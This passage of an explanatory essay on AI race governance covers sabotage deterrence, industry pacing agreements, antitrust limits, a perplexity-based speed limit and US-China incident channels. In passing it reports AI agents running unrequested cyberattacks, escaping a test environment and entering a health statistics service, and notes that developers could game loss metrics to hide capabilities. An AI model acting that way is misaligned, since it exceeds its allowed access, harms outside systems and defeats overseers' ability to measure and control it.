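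But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects could withstand hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### The pressure to strike early

A state that reaches superintelligence may be able to block any later attack, so each side has a reason to hurry and to strike early. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia and would be likely to misread what it saw.

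Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Their argument is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM creates the fear. MAIM could make leaders more or less likely to act on that fear, depending on the details, and the proposal includes several measures meant to keep a confrontation limited.

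The most important measure is an escalation ladder. Rivals would start with mild interference and move to harsher action only if the project continued, leaving time for talks at each step. They would also discuss red lines in advance, allow inspections and avoid hardening their projects in ways that looked like preparation for a dash. They would locate data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

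These measures are demanding for the states involved. Delaney suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into its projects and disrupt them without missiles. But a rival that can get in to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it. In the Perry World House volume, Mueller mentions the opposite approach to choosing sites, putting likely targets near civilians to make the threat to retaliate more believable.

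The mildest steps on the escalation ladder may also be the hardest for the victim to interpret. Covert sabotage is less provocative because the attacker can deny it, but it works as a warning only if the victim knows who did it and why. Engineers might mistake it for an ordinary technical fault. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can discourage a project by making it more likely to fail. But they also want early attacks to show where the red line is, and an anonymous attack does that badly.

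More severe attacks carry much greater risks. Mueller expects some limited attacks to fall below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, but neither side could be sure where that threshold was. Because the same data centres may support both the economy and the armed forces, a strike intended to stop one AI project could look like the start of a general war.

### Is the threat needed at all?

Fearon doubts that superintelligence would bring the dominance that makes sabotage seem necessary. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could fully test, and the defender could add decoys. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very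 hard to invade. Fearon argues that this would remain true even if the invader had an enormous lead in AI.

If leaders accepted this argument, they would have less reason to race or to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence and that no state can safely assume it won't. Mueller points out that even if Fearon is right, a mistaken belief in the threat could still lead to an attack.

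Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, with no single moment at which one side could seize control. The alternative based on this view, "Resilient Equilibrium", would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each kept up with the other and protected its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI industry harder to disrupt. Both plans would strengthen defences that must stay weak for MAIM to work. Neither would limit the pace of AI development, so they offer less protection than MAIM against a state that builds AI it cannot control.

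MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large data centres. Rivals could detect these activities more easily and would have more time to act, but states would have to give up or delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

According to Delaney, the choice between MAIM and an American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a long slowdown, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to let the United States dominate it. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause might accept some risk of war to get that pause.

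No government appears to have adopted MAIM as declared policy by late 2026. In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either Washington or Beijing was thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Either government may have secret plans for sabotage, but those plans can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

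## Agreements among AI companies and the laws behind them

Under a strategy of sabotage, AI companies are mainly targets, but they could also join an agreement. By late 2026, the heads of several companies were publicly asking for one.

### Why start with the companies?

Few companies develop frontier AI, which makes bargaining among them easier. Only six companies signed the White House's AI safety accord in September 2026, one of which, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. The developers' engineers also know what unreleased models can do and which safety tests are any good, while governments have to ask them. Companies can also act quickly, changing a policy in as little as a week.

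Many people inside these companies say that competition stops them from slowing down. In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The statement had 1,134 signatories at first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) and 1,386 by mid-September. They include Amodei, Jared Kaplan (Anthropic's chief science officer), Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI), and Shane Legg (a co-founder of Google DeepMind).

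They asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and that companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

If the signatories mean what they say, their situation looks more like a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma. But signatures alone, like promises in a Stag Hunt, are weak evidence of what anyone will do.

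In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

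Under the plan, each company first gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everybody keeping their current places, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself, while noting that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal.

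### What companies can promise one another

The least demanding promise is to share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum also tries to make safety tests comparable across companies. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Companies that run the same test can interpret each other's warnings.

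But the members decide what to disclose. The others would benefit most from knowing how close a company is to automating its own research, but that is also the information the company has most reason to hide. And no one who receives a warning is obliged to act on it.

A company can also promise to hold back if its rivals do. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A commits to testing thoroughly if B does and to rushing otherwise. B can no longer score 0 by rushing while A tests. It has to choose between −1 (both test) and −2 (both rush), so it tests. This works only if B believes A and A would find out in time that B was rushing. It also becomes fragile as the number of companies grows. If six companies must all take part, and each is 90% likely to do so independently of the rest, the agreement has only a 53% chance of forming.

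Most conditional promises have depended on what a company's own model can do. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed such commitments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, observed that people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can still support these promises, because they take effect only when a model crosses a threshold. It also warned that the promises rely on accurate tests and that the tests were not on track to be good enough.

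OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless developer could therefore lower the standard for others.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that is helping the leader has no reason to neglect safety to get ahead, so the clause would end the race when it was most dangerous. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and whether success is near. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also reported that OpenAI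 was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors who pay that much presumably don't expect it to help a competitor win.

Companies could instead agree to make winning less valuable. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely. If the winner of a race would earn 100 and the loser nothing, having to donate half would reduce the value of winning to 50, and a company should accept less danger to win.

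Shared ownership could do more. If each company owned 30% of the other, the winner would keep 70% of its profits and the loser would get 30%, which would shrink the gap between them from 100 percentage points to 40. Both arrangements face the commitment problem, because the winner has to keep its promise when it is richer and more powerful than ever and has the best lawyers and perhaps the best AI. Sharing profits also does little to restrain someone who wants to be first for reasons other than money.

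*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, comes closest to a full procedure:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

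Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to run a scheme in which AI developers pause when they find dangers in their models. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract, all hire the same auditor, or obey a law. The voluntary version may discourage thorough testing, because a developer that looks hard for dangers is the most likely to find one and have to stop. A shared auditor would help with that, but some lawyers would see it as a possible antitrust violation.

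### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge others by their effects on competition, under a test called the rule of reason. If rival companies agree to delay better products, customers get less than competition would have given them, whatever the motive.

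A safety rationale does not automatically exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that suppressing competition was justified because competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

The issue reached court in September 2026. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The allegation is unproven, but the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of talks with competitors.

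AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), expressed similar doubts about companies that request safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of corporate power also objected. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

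Neither Congress nor the antitrust agencies appear to have granted an exemption by early December 2026. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) did not want one. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many did want guidance. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. One expert thought an ordinary standards organisation might be enough.

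Antitrust law is a real obstacle to these agreements but may be a smaller one than the companies suggest. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Publishing safety research or designing a common test seems fairly safe legally. A joint decision about when to release the next model is much riskier, and a slowdown needs that sort of decision. Companies can avoid some of the risk if each adopts a limit independently. They can also lobby together for a law that binds all of them, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government.

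### OpenAI's proposal for limits that move

The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took staff through three proposals the industry had been discussing that autumn. On 22 November, Pachocki made one proposal public. Developers would commit not to exceed shared limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

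The main yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. This stage is pretraining. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens of text that it has not seen before,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>), and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

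A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both perplexity and loss, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. A limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other.

OpenAI published its own scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes clear that these numbers are the logarithm of perplexity. Press reports called them perplexity, but perplexity can't be less than 1.

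OpenAI has not suggested any numbers, but suppose the companies set the first limit at 0.75. A developer whose next model was heading for 0.74 would have to stop at 0.75 until it could show that its monitoring was good enough. The companies would then lower the limit to, say, 0.70. A rival at 0.85 could keep going until it reached the same limit, so the leader would gradually lose its advantage. This answers part of the complaint that limits protect leading companies from competition, but it also gives the leader a reason to refuse the agreement.

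Pretraining loss has advantages as a yardstick. It is a single number, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on loss will also still apply if researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, whereas a compute limit will not account for the improvement.

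On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the idea a broader purpose in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it.

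Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Of an institution's five jobs, the proposal begins to address sharing information but leaves verification and credible commitment almost entirely unresolved. Because it doesn't specify a numerical limit, a company can endorse it without giving up anything.

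### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which welcomed the proposal, offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's curve would help competitors see where the company stood. OpenAI had accepted a small competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic, its main rival, did the same within two weeks. This is an encouraging sign for cooperation, even though neither company had agreed to slow down.

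Kaplan then gave three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss is an incomplete measure because it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

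Mowshowitz finds the same gap over a longer period. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models hardly changed in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in those years came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of that progress.

Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. A developer could easily alter its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, auditors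 would need to read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Even honest companies could produce numbers that don't match, because each divides text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total loss of 80, a model that splits it into 100 tokens gets an average of 0.8 per token, while one that splits it into 80 tokens gets 1.0. The companies could fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set.

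Kaplan's last objection is that if only pretraining is limited, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both make their money from models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the objection doesn't obviously favour either company.

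Larsen and colleagues add a problem that would arise even if everyone complied. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented their companies from using. After a year, a company that broke the limit, or waited for it to loosen, could apply a year's discoveries all at once. Thieves could also pass the discoveries to a rival that had never accepted the limit. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into better pretraining methods, though that would be much harder to police than a numerical limit.

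They still support OpenAI's proposal if a reasonable third party acts as referee. A temporary delay gives time for safety work, and companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. That seems right, but only if people treat the first standard as a draft. They also find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on perplexity might come too late to prevent the acceleration it was meant to control.

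### How well have voluntary promises held up?

Anthropic is the clearest test of such promises because it had made one of the strongest. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

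The argument makes sense, because it reflects the fear in a social dilemma that others won't cooperate. But Anthropic's competitors were already well known when it made the promise in 2023. The company kept the promise while doing so required little sacrifice, and withdrew it as the capabilities it was meant for came closer.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* in The Next Web, the organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree on little except that Anthropic has been inconsistent.

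Amodei's (2026) defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that a responsible company can start a "race to the top". His example is that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and other companies then take an interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, and that the standard it sets is still far from adequate.

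Companies sometimes hold back to their own disadvantage. OpenAI reports that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, as it promised. But Basu recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. These cases suggest that companies take voluntary action more reliably after a frightening incident than before one.

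The US government's response to that run of incidents was another voluntary promise. On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here is the administration's new name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

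- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and Altman has suggested that they discuss perplexity at these meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

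Deadlines followed in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors will start a month before the minimum standards are due, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to slow down if an audit goes badly.

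### Laws that bind every competitor

If a law holds every developer to the same requirement, none of them falls behind competitors by meeting it, and they don't need an agreement that could violate antitrust law. Three American states have passed such laws for the largest developers.

| State law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
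| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' report *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's audit requirement for these companies as the first in any state.

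These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure helps with information and verification, and a company that publishes a safety framework can face penalties for ignoring it, which gives a voluntary promise some legal weight. But none of the duties in the table limits how fast a company can improve its models, and the penalties are modest. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. A fine that small won't outweigh the gain from rushing, so deterrence will have to come mainly from damage to a company's reputation.

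The federal government has used stronger powers with fewer rules. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order included a statement that it did not create a licence. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

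The episode shows that Washington can stop a release within days. But the government restricted one company at a time, which can send business to that company's competitors. The administration was also refusing to publish details of the framework in November, The Information reported, so companies had little way of knowing what standard they had to meet. And restricting releases doesn't stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one, the process that most worries Amodei and Pachocki.

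Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that would reach further. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei wants the law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply.

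Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. The details of any federal bill matter because a weak national law that cancels stronger state laws would leave every competitor equally free to rush.

Even a strong federal law would not bind Chinese developers. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that such measures work only if they are international. Amodei hopes to gain time by tightening export controls, and believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But with a lead of only some months, the United States could lose it within a year under a national limit on the speed of AI development. Congress would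 then have to choose between safety and competitive position, as the companies do now.

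## Step-by-step cooperation between states

An agreement with China could make that choice easier, but the two governments trust each other too little to accept limits on a technology that both consider vital. Supporters of gradual diplomacy would therefore have the governments begin with easy promises, such as warning each other about accidents or comparing safety tests. These promises bring officials into regular contact and let scientists on both sides settle some of the facts, and stricter rules could follow.

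The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments mostly agreed to do research and exchange information, and set no limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required cuts, and governments have tightened it several times since. But the climate convention of 1992 also began with research and general promises, and global emissions were still rising thirty years later. Ozone was an easier problem because a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody has a substitute that is as powerful but less dangerous.

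Small steps can also make cheating less tempting. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two parties who distrust each other can divide a large exchange into small ones and test each other's good faith at little risk. Suppose two states each hold safety information, and sharing it sets a state back 10 units but benefits the other by 15. If they exchange everything at once, each gains 5, but a state that takes the other's information and gives nothing gains 15. If they spread the exchange over ten equal rounds, a state that cheats in the first round gains an extra 1 but loses the 4.5 it would have gained from the other nine.

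Cheating becomes advantageous again in the last two rounds, though, and states that foresee the end may never start cooperating. With AI, the end could come when one side expects a decisive lead.

### Warning each other about accidents

An incident channel is a direct line for reporting that something has gone wrong. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it was an attack. Through the channel, the American side could promptly tell them what had happened and how to stop it. Such a channel is mainly a form of crisis management, with a little information sharing.

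A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose that out of 100 such intrusions, 20 are deliberate and 80 are accidents. The sending government reports 70 of the accidents, because it never learns of the other 10, and falsely reports 10 of the deliberate attacks as accidents. An alert then lowers the chance that an intrusion was deliberate from 20% to 12.5%, while silence raises it to 50%. Once a channel exists, an unreported accident therefore looks more suspicious than it did before. The channel's usefulness depends on how well companies monitor their own systems, and on whether alerts contain details the other side can check, such as the addresses of the servers involved.

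China and the United States agreed to set up such a channel in 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping first agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold talks on AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi visited Washington in September. The two leaders approved it during that visit.

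The Chinese and American texts nearly match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and promises "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which promises the same things but uses the administration's term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and the American text "by November 2026". In these passages, neither government accepts any limit on what it may build.

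Nor does either text define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still did not specify what either side must report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

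Borderline cases have already occurred. EconoTimes also reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health insurance statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to send an alert if the service had been Chinese, or whether OpenAI would have told Washington in time for an alert to be useful.

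A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of war. An AI version could require notification when, for example, an agent is operating outside its developer's control on foreign computers, or a frontier model's weights are stolen. Governments might resist reporting a theft because it would reveal their weak security.

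An AI channel needs staff who will answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The staff must also understand the systems and be able to reach both the companies and the armed forces quickly. In the September text, the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, since soldiers may be the first to decide whether an intrusion is an attack.

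### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not listed these topics.

It is unclear what the November round produced, or whether officials met separately for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor a working incident channel.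 The two governments do not appear to have published a joint result by early December, though officials may have made progress in private.

Bessent was more specific the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xi's statement about human control is consistent with this, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI, so the evidence for a military agreement comes only from the US side.

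Even if Beijing confirms the agreement, its wording is vague. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets after ten seconds counts as "involved", and a cyberattack may or may not count as a major military action. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower statement, which both governments published, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding would cover far more decisions but is less well documented publicly. The two countries had also declined to sign a broader declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

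The US and China continued to compete over technology throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

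Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Other analysts in the article think modest steps are possible. A more hopeful analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Both views fit events so far. The two governments took four months to move from agreeing to talk to agreeing on a channel, which is quick for diplomacy, but they have yet to show that either arrangement works.

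### Agreeing on the facts

A scientific panel collects evidence on a disputed subject and reports what experts agree on. This helps if governments are racing partly because they disagree about the danger. It can also give each state some of the assurance it needs in a Stag Hunt, since a rival whose own scientists have signed the same warning is more likely to halt.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to write an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, and its mandate excludes military uses. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others can discuss the panel's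 findings. It scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already brought together experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China and the United States. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. AI changes every month, so Bengio's team also published shorter updates between the yearly editions. A panel also relies on what developers reveal, and it cannot demand to see an unreleased model.

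National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often with early access from the developers. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes, which took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

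In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results. For example, if a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five on average, an institute that allows a single attempt will record a 20% success rate, while one that allows five attempts will see at least one success 67% of the time. Two governments could conclude from those numbers that they had tested very different models.

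Common standards solve this problem by fixing the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and the score that counts as dangerous. States can agree on them fairly easily when all gain from using the same method and none has a strong preference about which. Agreement gets harder when the chosen method would put one country's models over the threshold.

Through joint testing, states mostly share information, but they also build some of the skills and trust that verification needs. However, the institutes test what developers choose to give them, and testing a public model with friendly states is much less demanding than inspecting a rival's secret one. Including China would make the network more useful for preventing conflict, but members would be more cautious about what they share. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that China and the United States could begin by exchanging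 non-sensitive technical information.

### Certifying whole countries

None of these measures penalises a state that ignores it. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to add penalties in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their scheme would work as follows:

1. States create an international AI organisation and agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. The organisation examines whether each country's laws and regulators meet those standards. It certifies the country as a whole and leaves individual companies to the national regulator.
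3. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips and other inputs that AI needs.

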